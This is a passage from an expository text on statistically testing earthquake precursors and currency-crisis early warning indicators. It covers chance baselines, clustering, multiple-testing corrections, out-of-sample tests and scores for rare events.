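When alarms cover regions as well as periods, a forecaster can also get a significant result just by knowing where earthquakes usually happen, which past catalogues show. Suppose one of two equal-sized regions has nine tenths of the earthquakes, and the forecaster keeps a permanent alarm on there and none in the other. Measured by area, τ is 0.5, and if the alarm catches nine earthquakes out of ten, the binomial test gives p = 0.011.

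Weighting regions by their past earthquakes, as some seismologists do, solves this problem. If *wᵢ* is region *i*'s usual share of earthquakes and *τᵢ* is the fraction of time it spends under alarm, then

$$\tau = \sum_i w_i \tau_i.$$

The permanent alarm now has τ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and nine hits out of ten give p = 0.74. Molchan proved that only these weights put all random guessing on the diagonal, however a forecaster distributes it among regions. He suggests weighting by population density to study the social and economic side of prediction, but with any weights other than these, the distance from the diagonal no longer measures skill.

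Very large earthquakes are too rare to show reliably what share of them occurs in each small region. For the M8 algorithm, Molchan and Romashkova estimated these shares from about 8,500 earthquakes above magnitude 5.5. They report two values of τ because that estimate is uncertain.

Even with the right weights, pooling regions can hide skill. Kagan's 1996 paper gives an example with five regions, each under alarm for a tenth of the time. Four regions have one earthquake each and the fifth has 21. If the alarms catch one earthquake in each region, there are five hits, compared with 2.5 expected by chance, and p is about 0.11. But the probability of catching the only earthquake in each of four regions by chance is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The pooled test counts each of those four hits the same as a hit in the region with 21 earthquakes.

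The gambling score rewards hits more when they were harder to guess. Before each alarm, a reference model provides the probability *p* that an earthquake will occur within it. The forecaster bets one reputation credit, loses it if no earthquake occurs, and wins (1 − *p*)/*p* credits if one does. If *p* is 10 per cent, a hit earns nine credits. For any *p*, the bet breaks even on average if the reference model is right.

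In *Risk and return*, Zechar and Zhuang (2010) scored 29 alarms from the RTP algorithm in this way. The total was +84.4 credits when they resolved every doubtful case in RTP's favour and −4.15 under a strict reading. Much of the difference came from a Californian earthquake to which the reference model had given a probability of 2.3 per cent. That hit was worth 43 credits, but it was disputed whether RTP's developers had properly specified the alarm in advance. Seven large earthquakes that struck outside any alarm did not affect the total, because Zechar and Zhuang treated the absence of an alarm as no bet.

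Molchan and Romashkova found that the significance of a gambling score depends strongly on how the analyst chooses to weight each bet and divide up the alarms. They therefore consider the plain hit count with τ more reliable.

### Placing the alarms at random

The binomial formula assumes that earthquakes are independent. A simulation can avoid that assumption by leaving the earthquakes where they are and moving the alarms. Mulargia, Gasperini and colleagues (2015) describe roughly the following procedure in *Purported precursors*.

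1. Put the alarms, with their actual durations, in a random order.
2. Take the time during which no alarm was on and mark random points along it.
3. Insert one alarm at each point, so that the alarms don't overlap and their total length stays the same.
4. Count the hits by the same rules as for the real alarms.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of runs that score at least as well as the real alarms.

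Mulargia and colleagues used it on precursors that Italy's civil protection department had paid researchers to investigate after the destructive earthquakes of 2009 and 2012. One was radon in a well in north-eastern Italy. They tried 16 combinations of warning window and distance from the well, and random alarms did at least as well as the real ones in 8 to 93 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. They don't count the 8 per cent as significant, since the best of 16 attempts will often look good by luck. A second set of measurements, from wells in Emilia-Romagna, gave 73 alarms, 20 of which were followed by an earthquake. Random alarms matched that in 80 per cent of 10,000 runs.

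Radon was associated with earthquakes, but in several of the combinations the association was stronger when the radon came after the earthquake. Mulargia and colleagues think that earthquakes crush the local rock, which then releases the gas. When earthquakes cluster, radon released by one can look like a precursor of the next.

Random placement gives a third answer for the record with ten earthquakes, five of them in one cluster. If the alarms are much longer than a week, they either catch the whole cluster or miss it. A random set of alarms catches the cluster about a fifth of the time, so it gets five or more hits about that often.

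| What the analyst assumes about chance | p |
|---|---|
| All ten earthquakes fall independently, five hits | 0.033 |
| The earthquakes stay put and the alarms move, five hits | 0.20 |
| The cluster counts as one event, one hit in six | 0.74 |

The last two figures differ because they count hits differently. Random placement still counts five hits, and its figure is how often chance would produce at least that many. Merging the cluster leaves one hit, which is easier to get by chance.

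The alternative is to hold the alarms fixed and shuffle the earthquakes. An analyst usually keeps each earthquake's location and magnitude but gives it the date of another earthquake in the catalogue. This preserves the difference between active and quiet regions but breaks up local clusters, because an aftershock rarely ends up with a date close to its main shock's. The shuffled earthquakes are almost independent of one another, so the test is likely to underestimate how many hits luck can produce when real earthquakes come in bursts.

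Shuffling also assumes that the alarms would have been the same if the earthquakes had come at other times, which is false for any forecaster who reacts to recent earthquakes. Placing the alarms at random times keeps the earthquake clusters intact but doesn't fully solve this problem. A rule that turns on an alarm after every earthquake would still beat random alarms, because earthquakes tend to follow earthquakes.

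### The dispute over the VAN predictions

In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, began reporting low-frequency electrical signals before earthquakes in Greece. Their method is called VAN, after their initials. Much of the statistical argument about VAN concerns one list of predictions they issued between January 1987 and November 1989.

Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, concluded that VAN's successful predictions were luck. Their null hypothesis, the account of chance that a test tries to reject, was that predictions and earthquakes formed two steady series with no connection in time. VAN's rules for a successful prediction were ambiguous, so they tried every combination of time windows (11 or 22 days), distances (30 or 120 kilometres) and several magnitude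 limits. The best result for VAN had p = 0.17. When they reversed time, they found a connection too strong to be luck. Earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more tended to come before VAN predictions for the same place and magnitude.

Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues (1996), in *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method*, reply that four independent studies of the same list found success far beyond chance. Kagan names three teams that found a significant connection: Hamada, Takayama, and Shnirman and colleagues. Their rules differed. Hamada allowed 22 days for an earthquake to occur, while Shnirman's team allowed 42. Hamada accounted for location only approximately, and Shnirman's team ignored it, so a chance hit in its test had to match only in time. Shnirman's team reported four earthquakes predicted and one failure, but only after changing the magnitude limit, the alarm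 length and the catalogue.

VAN's supporters also criticized Mulargia and Gasperini's test, which had gone against them. Polygiannakis, Eftaxias and Vallianatos (1993), in *Evaluation of the Success of Earthquake Predictions Beyond Chance*, argued that the procedure would reject even a perfect prediction method. Supporters compared the error to confusing the expected number of heads in several coin tosses with the probability of at least one head. Two tosses give one head on average, but none a quarter of the time. Lazaridou and Varotsos (1996), in *Reply to 'The VAN earthquake predictions'*, add that Rhoades and Evison, who were outside the VAN group, had also found a technical flaw in the procedure.

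According to Kagan, none of these tests, favourable or unfavourable, had dealt properly with aftershocks. He ran his own test, using updated rules from the VAN group and 28 predictions. His null hypothesis was that the earthquakes' dates were interchangeable, so he shuffled them a million times while keeping the locations and magnitudes. He then repeated the test with another catalogue and with some of the clustered earthquakes removed.

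| Alarms and earthquakes | Hits | Expected by chance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, Greek catalogue | 7 | 3.3 | 0.036 |
| VAN, US catalogue | 6 | not stated | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| VAN, Greek catalogue, light removal of clusters | 6 | 2.5 | 0.033 |
| VAN, Greek catalogue, heavier removal of clusters | 3 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| An alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, Greek catalogue | 7 | 2.2 | 0.004 |

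Four of the seven hits in the first row, which appears to favour VAN, were earthquakes that struck within 20 days and 20 kilometres of one another in May and June 1988. Removing such clusters can make the result insignificant, depending on how the analyst defines a cluster. Kagan notes that no standard definition exists. For these two rows, he also removed nine predictions that came within 11 days of an earlier one.

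The last row weakens VAN's case most. Kagan's simple rule used no electrical measurements, yet it matched VAN's seven hits with fewer expected by chance. He chose its two adjustable settings after some experimenting, so its p-value of 0.004 is too low. But VAN had at least six such settings, and its proponents had revised VAN's rules after seeing the data.

Kagan concludes that VAN's success might come from those revisions or from clustering. He allows that the electrical signals may be real but says any connection to earthquakes must be weak. He also suggests that the researchers may have read the signals differently during active periods, since they had no formal procedure for reading them. That would help explain why predictions came more reliably after earthquakes than before them.

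Fitting an alarm to known earthquakes remains a problem in later work from Athens. Sarlis, Christopoulos and Skordas (2017), in *Minima of the fluctuations of the order parameter of seismicity worldwide*, report a hit rate of 100 per cent and a false alarm rate of 6.67 per cent for earthquakes above magnitude 8.4. Their signal is a dip in a measure of how worldwide seismic activity fluctuates. They set the threshold at the shallowest dip that had preceded one of these earthquakes, which guaranteed the perfect hit rate. They acknowledge that a slightly stricter threshold would have missed the 2012 Indian Ocean earthquake and lowered the hit rate to 80 per cent.

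### A rule that uses only clustering

Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, set out to show how easily a prediction method can pass a shuffling test. Their rule was that after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or greater, another at least as large would follow within 21 days and 50 kilometres. They applied it to the 2,013 such earthquakes in a worldwide catalogue for 2000 to 2004.

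Aftershocks would have inflated the rule's score, so Luen and Stark did not count a hit for any earthquake that followed a larger one in the same area within 21 days. The rule still scored 85 hits, or 4.2 per cent of the earthquakes. They then kept the alarms fixed and shuffled the earthquakes' dates 1,000 times. The most hits in any shuffle was 48, so p was below 0.001.

The rule has no theory behind it and misses about 95 earthquakes in 100. It passes the test because shuffling the earthquakes removes their clustering. Rejecting the null hypothesis showed only that earthquake dates aren't interchangeable, which seismologists already knew. Luen and Stark stress that they were not proposing a good predictor, and they attribute the rule's success to a bad test.

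Their figures also show how much the choice of baseline matters. The alarms covered at most 0.036 per cent of the total area and time (the Earth's surface over the five years). If earthquakes were equally likely everywhere, luck would produce fewer than one hit. Once the shuffling accounts for where earthquakes usually occur, luck can produce as many as 48. A forecaster could therefore present the same 85 hits as more than 100 times the chance baseline or as less than twice the best result from luck.

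The rule looked less impressive on a smaller sample, the 207 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or greater in 2004. It scored seven hits, the best shuffle scored ten, and p was 0.041. In a small sample, the effect of clustering can be just as hard to detect as real skill.

### Beating a reference model

Luen and Stark recommend leaving the earthquakes as they happened and comparing a forecaster with a simple rule. In their analogy with rain, predicting that tomorrow will be like today works fairly well, so a meteorologist who can't do better adds little. The equivalent for earthquakes is an alarm after every sizeable shock. An indicator must beat both blind chance and a simple forecast of this kind, called a reference model.

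To compare the two methods fairly, an analyst gives them the same alarm fraction and then counts hits. Stark had earlier suggested thinning out the simple rule's alarms by tossing a biased coin after each earthquake and turning on the alarm only if it lands heads. By changing the bias, the analyst can bring the total alarm time close to that of the indicator under test.

The right reference model depends on what the indicator's proponents claim. A map of past earthquakes may be enough to test a claim about where earthquakes will strike. Zechar and Jordan used such a map, a smoothed record of past seismicity called relative intensity, to judge a ten-year experiment in predicting Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. They compared it with an algorithm that searches for changing patterns and with the US Geological Survey's hazard map, which includes information about faults. Neither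 did significantly better. A claim about timing needs a reference that includes clustering, because a map of past earthquakes gives the same forecast every week.

Forecasts that give probabilities instead of alarms need a reference model too. If a forecast gave probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th earthquake that occurred, and the reference gave it *qᵢ*, the information score is

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

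A score of one bit means that the forecast gave the earthquakes, on geometric average, twice the probability that the reference model did. Kagan's 2007 paper cites 1.58 bits for a model that forecasts central Californian earthquakes from earlier ones. That is about three times the probability under a Poisson model, in which earthquakes occur at a steady average rate and don't trigger each other. An electrical or chemical precursor with the same score against that baseline might therefore add no information beyond the earthquake catalogue. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) describes measuring information gain against reference models that include clustering.

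An indicator can lose to the reference model and still improve it. Suppose 20 large earthquakes each trigger a week-long alarm under the simple rule, and another earthquake follows in four of those weeks. An electrical signal appeared in eight of the 20 weeks, and all four earthquakes fell in those eight. If the signal had no connection with the earthquakes, the probability of this would be

$$\frac{8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5}{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17} = 0.014.$$

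Clustering can't easily explain such a result, because all 20 weeks came straight after a large earthquake. The signal would be useful for deciding which of the simple rule's alarms to keep, even if it caught fewer earthquakes on its own.

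## What happens when many candidate indicators are tested together?

The binomial test's p-value is valid for an indicator the analyst picked before looking at its record. In a record with ten independent events and alarms covering a fifth of the time, five hits gave p = 0.033. But an analyst who tries 100 indicators on that record and reports the best needs to know how well the best of 100 would do by chance.

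Suppose all 100 are worthless, with no connection to the events or to one another. On average, about three of them will score five or more hits, and the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0328)^{100} = 0.96.$$

| Hits out of 10 | Chance that one worthless indicator does at least this well | Expected number among 100 | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.033 | 3.3 | 96% |
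| 6 | 0.0064 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.00086 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.00008 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

A best score of five or six hits is therefore about what the analyst should expect if none of the indicators works.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, so seven hits out of ten are no longer enough and an indicator needs at least eight. The correction is valid however the indicators are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

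The Bonferroni correction can also reject good indicators. If it raises the pass mark from five hits in ten events to eight, an indicator that really catches 60 per cent of events will pass only 17 per cent of the time, down from 83 per cent. The correction suits short lists of candidates and cases where a single false claim would do serious damage.

Often the analyst wants a shortlist for further testing, where a few worthless entries do little harm. For this purpose the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of worthless indicators among those selected. It resembles the false alarm ratio, but counts indicators instead of alarms. Their procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

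$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where *q* is the share of worthless indicators the analyst will tolerate. It then selects the first *k*.

Suppose that, of 100 indicators, one has eight hits, three have seven, five have six and the rest have fewer. Nine indicators have at least six hits, and chance alone would produce 0.64 such indicators on average, or 7 per cent of the nine. Four have at least seven hits, and chance would produce 0.09 on average, or 2 per cent of the four. With *q* at 5 per cent, the procedure keeps those four, while the Bonferroni correction keeps only one. The guarantee holds for independent indicators and for some kinds of positive correlation, but not for all patterns of correlation.

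Economic indicators often move together, since a country that is losing exports is often losing reserves too. A permutation test on the best score accounts for this by leaving the indicators unchanged and randomly moving the events. To keep the events' clusters, the analyst can shift the whole event record by a random amount and wrap its end round to the beginning. In each run, the analyst scores every indicator but records only the best score, then compares the best score from the real data with those from the runs.

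Every run uses the same set of indicators, which preserves their correlations. If the 100 indicators were 20 copies each of five indicators, the best would reach six hits by luck in 3 per cent of runs, so the threshold would be six hits, compared with eight under Bonferroni. The test requires the full data for every candidate, including those that failed.

### Tests that nobody counts

An analyst who tries several thresholds for each indicator runs more tests than there are indicators. With ten events, an indicator needs four hits to pass a test at the 5 per cent level if its alarms cover 10 per cent of the time, five hits if they cover 20 per cent and six if they cover 30 per cent. When only one of these thresholds is used, 1.3, 3.3 and 4.7 per cent of worthless indicators pass, respectively. When the analyst can pick whichever threshold works, 6.5 per cent pass, about twice as many as with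 the threshold fixed at 20 per cent.

Trying several warning windows and event definitions further increases the number of tests. Five thresholds, three windows and two definitions make 30 versions of each indicator, or 3,000 versions of 100 indicators. A Bonferroni correction would then require nine hits out of ten, which is too strict because many of the versions are nearly identical. A permutation test can instead repeat the search across every threshold, window and definition in each run, but it can't correct for choices that the analyst has forgotten or left out of the write-up.

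### Fifteen indicators of currency crises

Kaminsky and colleagues tested 15 monthly indicators of currency crises in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. They chose the indicators based on theory and the availability of data. To identify crises, they used a monthly index that combines a currency's depreciation with the country's loss of foreign reserves. A crisis occurs when the index rises more than three standard deviations above its average, and a signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months.

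Each threshold is a percentile of a country's own history. With a threshold at the 10th percentile for exports, for instance, the indicator signals in the 10% of months when that country's export growth was lowest. The researchers used the same percentile for all countries and picked the one that gave the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate.

Berg and Pattillo (1999) list the original ratios in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* and try to reproduce them for the same countries and years. *Early Warning System* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) adds five countries and gives the share of crises called, meaning those with at least one signal in the preceding 24 months. In the table, M1 is narrow money, mainly cash and current accounts, and M2 is broader and includes savings deposits.

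| Indicator | Original ratio | Berg and Pattillo | Goldstein and colleagues | Share of crises called, 25 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate (deviation from trend) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 58% |
| Exports | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 80% |
| Stock prices | 0.47 | 1.81 | 0.46 | 66% |
| M2 relative to reserves | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Output | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 71% |
| Excess M1 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 57% |
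| Reserves | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 72% |
| M2 multiplier | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 72% |
| Domestic credit relative to GDP | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 57% |
| Terms of trade | 0.77 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 77% |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 89% |
| Imports | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.87 | 59% |
| Bank deposits | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 43% |
| Lending rate relative to deposit rate | 1.69 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 63% |
| Gap between foreign and domestic real interest rates | unclear | 1.97 | 1.00 | 86% |

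(For the last row, Berg and Pattillo print the same original figures as for the real interest rate, which may be a misprint. Kaminsky and colleagues list this indicator among those the evidence did not support.)

Berg and Pattillo counted 12 of the 15 original ratios below one, the value that means no skill, but only eight in their own reconstruction. A worthless indicator's ratio falls below one about half the time at a fixed threshold, and more often when the analyst picks the best of several, so eight out of 15 is no better than chance. A ratio should therefore be judged by how far below one it falls. Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin (2010), in *How to evaluate an early warning system?*, complain that researchers compared ratios and declared the lower one better without testing whether the difference could be luck.

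When Berg and Pattillo reconstructed the ranking, the stock price indicator fell from third place to second from last. They could not match 14 of the 76 original crisis dates, and small revisions to the published economic statistics can strongly affect the results. Apart from its top entry, the ranking is only loosely established because it is so sensitive to how the data were prepared.

Goldstein and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their ranking is almost identical to the original, and they infer that the indicators would probably perform similarly in countries outside the sample. But 20 of their 25 countries were also in the original study, so they used most of the crises that produced the ranking to confirm it.

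### Why the ratio favours alarms that almost never sound

The noise-to-signal ratio measures how much a signal should change someone's expectations. If *b* is the base rate, then

$$\text{odds of a crisis after a signal} = \frac{b}{1-b} \div \frac{F}{H}.$$

In the 25-country data, about 27 per cent of months were followed by a crisis within the window, which gives odds of 0.37. Dividing those odds by the real exchange rate's ratio of 0.22 gives odds of 1.7, or a probability of 63 per cent, close to the observed 62 per cent.

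The formula doesn't depend on how often the signal appears. An indicator that signalled in a single month and happened to be right would have no false alarms, so its ratio would be zero, the best possible, even if it missed every other crisis.

In the invented record of 100 months and ten events, the ratios at the high, middle and low thresholds are 0.11, 0.26 and 0.44. Minimizing the ratio again selects the high threshold, which catches the fewest events and has the lowest Peirce score.

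The same preference shaped the currency study. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, rebuilt the system at the US Federal Reserve, searching only for thresholds that put 10 to 20 per cent of months under alarm. Most indicators ended up at 10 per cent, the strictest threshold available. An optimum at the edge of the range usually means that a wider range would have produced a stricter threshold, so the limit determined how often the alarms sounded more than the ratio did.

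Limiting the alarm to 10 per cent of months also caps the hit rate. Edison gives the example of a country with 300 months of data and four crises, which make up to 96 pre-crisis months. An alarm that is on for 30 months can cover at most 31 per cent of those pre-crisis months.

Because thresholds are percentiles of each country's own history, every country gets the same share of alarms over the fitted period, whether or not it is prone to crises. Bespalova (2015), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly…signals of currency crises*, counts this as a flaw. Berg and Pattillo discuss Furman and Stiglitz's argument that such thresholds make the system too quick to predict crises in historically calm countries. They reply that a doctor looking for illness asks whether a patient has lost weight, not how the weight compares with a standard chart. They also found no systematic excess of predicted crises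 in calm countries.

Edison therefore also ranked the indicators by the share of crises they called. The real exchange rate ranked first by the ratio but 15th by this measure. It had stayed overvalued for long stretches before some crises, which produced many correct signals, but it gave no signal before many others. In Mexico, each of its 31 monthly signals fell inside one of four crisis windows. This gives a perfect ratio of zero, but the 31 signals represent at most four successes.

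The share of crises called has its own problem, because one signal in 24 months is enough. If an indicator were on in a random tenth of months, the chance of at least one signal in a given window would be

$$1 - 0.9^{24} = 0.92.$$

If an indicator's signals came in six-month runs separated by random gaps, it would signal only about 40 per cent of crises by chance. A hit rate of 70 per cent could therefore be well above or well below chance, depending on how the signals cluster. In the 25-country data, the gap between foreign and domestic interest rates signalled 86 per cent of crises, but its noise-to-signal ratio was 1.00, which means it did no better than chance.

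### How much of the ranking survives a correction?

A rough calculation can allow for both the overlapping windows and the 15 candidates. Suppose each indicator is on for a tenth of the 26 years in each of the 25 countries, which gives it about 780 months of signals. Signals close together share most of their 24-month windows, so a cautious analyst might count every 24 months of signals as one, leaving about 32 independent signals.

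A crisis followed 62 per cent of the real exchange rate's signals, which would be 20 out of 32. With a base rate of 27 per cent, the probability of at least 20 by chance is about 0.00003. The real exchange rate still passes after correcting for the number of tests. Multiplying the probability by 15, for the 15 indicators, gives 0.0004, and multiplying it by 165, for 11 thresholds on each indicator, gives 0.005.

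For stock prices, the second-best indicator, the same calculation gives 15 out of 32 and p = 0.013. For exports, it gives about 14 and p = 0.03. Neither result is significant after multiplying the p-value by 15, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also keeps only the real exchange rate. The figure of 32 is uncertain. Crises that spread between neighbouring countries would reduce it, while short, scattered signals would increase it. But the calculation shows that 780 months of signals can contain little independent evidence, perhaps enough to show clearly that one indicator out of 15 beats chance.

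Other evidence supports the real exchange rate as an indicator. It ranked first by the ratio in each reconstruction, in Latin America and Asia separately, and when Edison redefined a crisis by depreciation alone.

One reason for caution is that the indicator measures deviation from a trend, and an analyst who fits that trend to the whole record includes the currency's fall after each crisis. The currency then looks more overvalued before the crisis than it would have looked at the time. The percentile thresholds have the same weakness when they come from the full record. Only a test on later crises, using information from before them, can rule out this hindsight bias.

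### The test on the Asian crisis

In July 1997 Thailand's currency collapsed, and crises spread across Asia. Berg and Pattillo asked how well models designed before 1997 would have predicted them. They fitted the thresholds to data ending in April 1995, because an analyst in April 1997 could not yet know whether a crisis would follow within 24 months of any later month. They dropped the five European countries and added eight emerging economies, for a total of 23 countries.

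Berg and Pattillo combined the informative indicators into one index, using Kaminsky's method of weighting each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. They converted each level of the index into a probability based on how often a crisis had followed that level in the past. In the table, an alarm is any probability above 25 per cent. The rates and scores are calculated from Berg and Pattillo's counts.

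| | Fitted period, 1970 to April 1995 | New period, May 1995 to December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Country-months | 6,860 | 460 |
| Base rate | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Hit rate | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| False alarm rate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Peirce score | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The Peirce score fell by more than half. The false alarm ratio does not show this decline because crises were more common in the new period, so any alarm was more likely to be correct. At the old base rate, the same hit rate and false alarm rate would have made about 73 per cent of alarms false.

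The alarms had 31 hits, compared with 22 expected by chance. Berg and Pattillo's test gives p = 0.014, so they conclude that the index did better than guesswork. The evidence for skill is weaker than that p-value suggests, because the test assumes that the 460 country-months are independent. Each country supplied only 20 months, with windows that overlap almost completely, and the 122 pre-crisis months could have come from as few as seven countries. Candelon and colleagues note that forecasting over a window longer than one period makes the crisis data correlated from month to month.

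The noise-to-signal ratio again favours an indicator that rarely raises an alarm. With a 50 per cent cutoff, the index raised six alarms, five of them correct. Its ratio improved from 0.61 to 0.07, but it caught only five of the 122 pre-crisis months.

Berg and Pattillo also ranked countries by their average predicted probability for 1996 and by the severity of their crises in 1997. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.54 (p = 0.007), and the forecasts explained 28 per cent of the variation. This is better evidence because each country counts once, though crises that spread between neighbours are still not independent.

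The index would have been a poor guide to which countries were in danger. In 1996 it gave Brazil and the Philippines crisis probabilities above 30 per cent, though neither had a crisis at that time under the study's definition. Thailand and Indonesia, which did have crises, stayed below 17 per cent, as did Argentina and Mexico, which had none.

Berg and Pattillo added two variables, the current account and the level of M2 relative to reserves, which economists had already considered important before 1997. This raised the hit rate to 32 per cent and the correlation to 0.60. They admit that adding these variables departs from a pure test on new data. They also used revised statistics, which a forecaster in 1996 would not have had.

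Two rival models did worse. Frankel and Rose's model estimated the probability of a crash from annual data, and its forecasts for 1997 were not significantly correlated with what happened. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's model explained 69 per cent of the variation in crisis severity among 20 countries after Mexico's crisis of December 1994, but no version of it explained more than 5 per cent for 1997.

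In 1998 Tornell published a modified version that, fitted only to the Mexican episode, predicted the 1997 crises well. Berg and Pattillo object that he made the modifications after 1997, and write that "we can be confident that future papers will predict past crises". The coefficients came from earlier data, but he could choose the model knowing what had happened in 1997. Bussière and Mulder later found that the modified model did poorly on the crises of 1998.

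### Did the signals approach see Asia coming?

Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, defends the signals approach. She concludes that clear signs of distress appeared in the Asian economies as early as 18 months before their currencies collapsed. This fits Berg and Pattillo's finding of some skill, but signs of distress before a crisis are evidence of skill only if they are less common in countries and years without one. Berg and Pattillo note that one of her earlier papers gave forecasts for new data without testing whether they beat guesswork.

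Edison's results are mixed. She expanded the sample to 28 countries, fitted thresholds to data ending in April 1995 and tracked the signals after that date. In Thailand six indicators were signalling in May and June 1997, just before the collapse, but few signalled in Indonesia.

In December 1996 her system gave the highest crisis probabilities to Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Colombia, followed by Malaysia, the Philippines, Turkey and India. She reports that seven of the eight, all except India, later had either a crisis or persistent economic and financial difficulties. "Persistent difficulties" is a much looser event than the crisis her model was built to predict, which makes the seven hits less impressive. She also doesn't say how many of the countries with low probabilities had difficulties, so nobody can work out how many hits to expect by chance.

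The strict definition is also unstable. It marks a crisis when the index of market pressure is extreme for that country, so after one very large crisis, earlier ones may no longer count. Edison's method finds five crises in Malaysia with data up to April 1995, but only the 1997 crisis with data up to 1999. Researchers who tuned thresholds to the earlier five would have been fitting them to events that the same definition later stopped counting as crises.

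She had also lowered the threshold for a crisis from 3 standard deviations to 2.5, because this identified more crises and agreed better with the original dates. The choice is reasonable, but it is one more adjustment that a count of 15 indicators leaves out.

### Thresholds fitted to the past

When researchers tune a threshold to past crises, they fit it partly to chance patterns in the data. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* argues that optimized thresholds "find signal in noise", so their results look too good on the old data and, more often than not, disappoint on new data. The threshold also shifts whenever new observations arrive, so a country can move in or out of alarm without any change in its economy. The paper proposes fixing the threshold beforehand or building the policymaker's preferences into the estimation.

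Berg and Pattillo question whether currency indicators have special thresholds. In related work, they used the same data in a probit regression, which lets the probability of a crisis change gradually with each indicator. The regression generally forecast better than the signals approach, and they found little evidence that crossing a particular value matters.

Candelon and colleagues choose thresholds by balancing the hit rate against the false alarm rate, which removes the noise-to-signal ratio's bias toward thresholds that rarely signal. Their best model correctly classifies more than 67.9 per cent of crisis periods and 61 per cent of calm periods in each of 12 countries. However, it uses a separate threshold for each country, whereas Kaminsky and colleagues used one per indicator. Tuning 12 thresholds can lead to overfitting even when the criterion for choosing them is less biased.

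Bespalova selects thresholds on data from 1970 to 1995 and tests them on data from 1996 to 2002. She also replaces the 24-month window with fixed horizons of 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months, because a long window counts a signal as good without showing how much warning it gave. But eight indicators at seven horizons make 56 tests, of which about three would pass at the 5 per cent level by luck. Kaminsky and her co-authors had also already picked these eight indicators as good predictors, using much of the same earlier data. That selection favours the indicators' scores for 1970 to 1995, so only the later years can provide a fair test.

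## How do rare events and unequal costs change what a score means?

Berg and Pattillo's currency index lost skill, but its false alarm ratio stayed steady because crises became more frequent. When events become rarer, an indicator can keep all its skill while nearly all its alarms turn out to be false.

### From an alarm to a probability

Let *b* be the base rate. A share *Hb* of all periods contain both an event and an alarm, and a share *F*(1 − *b*) contain an alarm but no event. Dividing the periods that have both by all the periods with an alarm gives

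$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{Hb}{Hb + F(1-b)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. It converts H, the probability of an alarm given an event, into the probability of an event given an alarm, which is one minus the false alarm ratio.

One example is an indicator that runs for 100,000 periods, catches 80 per cent of events and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet periods.

| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | Probability of an event after an alarm |
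|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The indicator is equally good in all three rows, with a Peirce score of 0.75. In each row, an alarm multiplies the odds of an event by 16, the inverse of the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio. That makes an event likely if its odds were 1 to 9 before the alarm, but still very unlikely if they were 1 to 999.

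At the lowest base rate, catching every event would raise the probability that an alarm is right only from 1.6 to 2.0 per cent. For most alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to below 0.08 per cent. Adding a second indicator with the same two rates would help more than improving the hit rate, provided its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Simultaneous alarms from both would multiply the odds of an event by 256, giving a probability of 20 per cent.

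The base rate of a rare event is also hard to estimate. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the probability of the event after an alarm could be anywhere from 1.6 to 14 per cent, even if the analyst knows H and F exactly.

### Why scores break down for very rare events

As the event becomes rarer across the three base rates, this indicator's Heidke score falls from 0.68 to 0.22 to 0.03 and its Gilbert score falls from 0.51 to 0.13 to 0.01, although its skill does not change. Both scores fall because they compare hits beyond those expected by chance with errors, and false alarms stay near 5,000 while the number of possible hits shrinks.

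*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) recommends measures that depend only on H and F, such as the Peirce score and the odds ratio. It compares forecasting to medical screening, where a test's chance of detecting a disease in a sick patient doesn't depend on how many other people are sick. Such measures let an analyst compare years that had different numbers of events.

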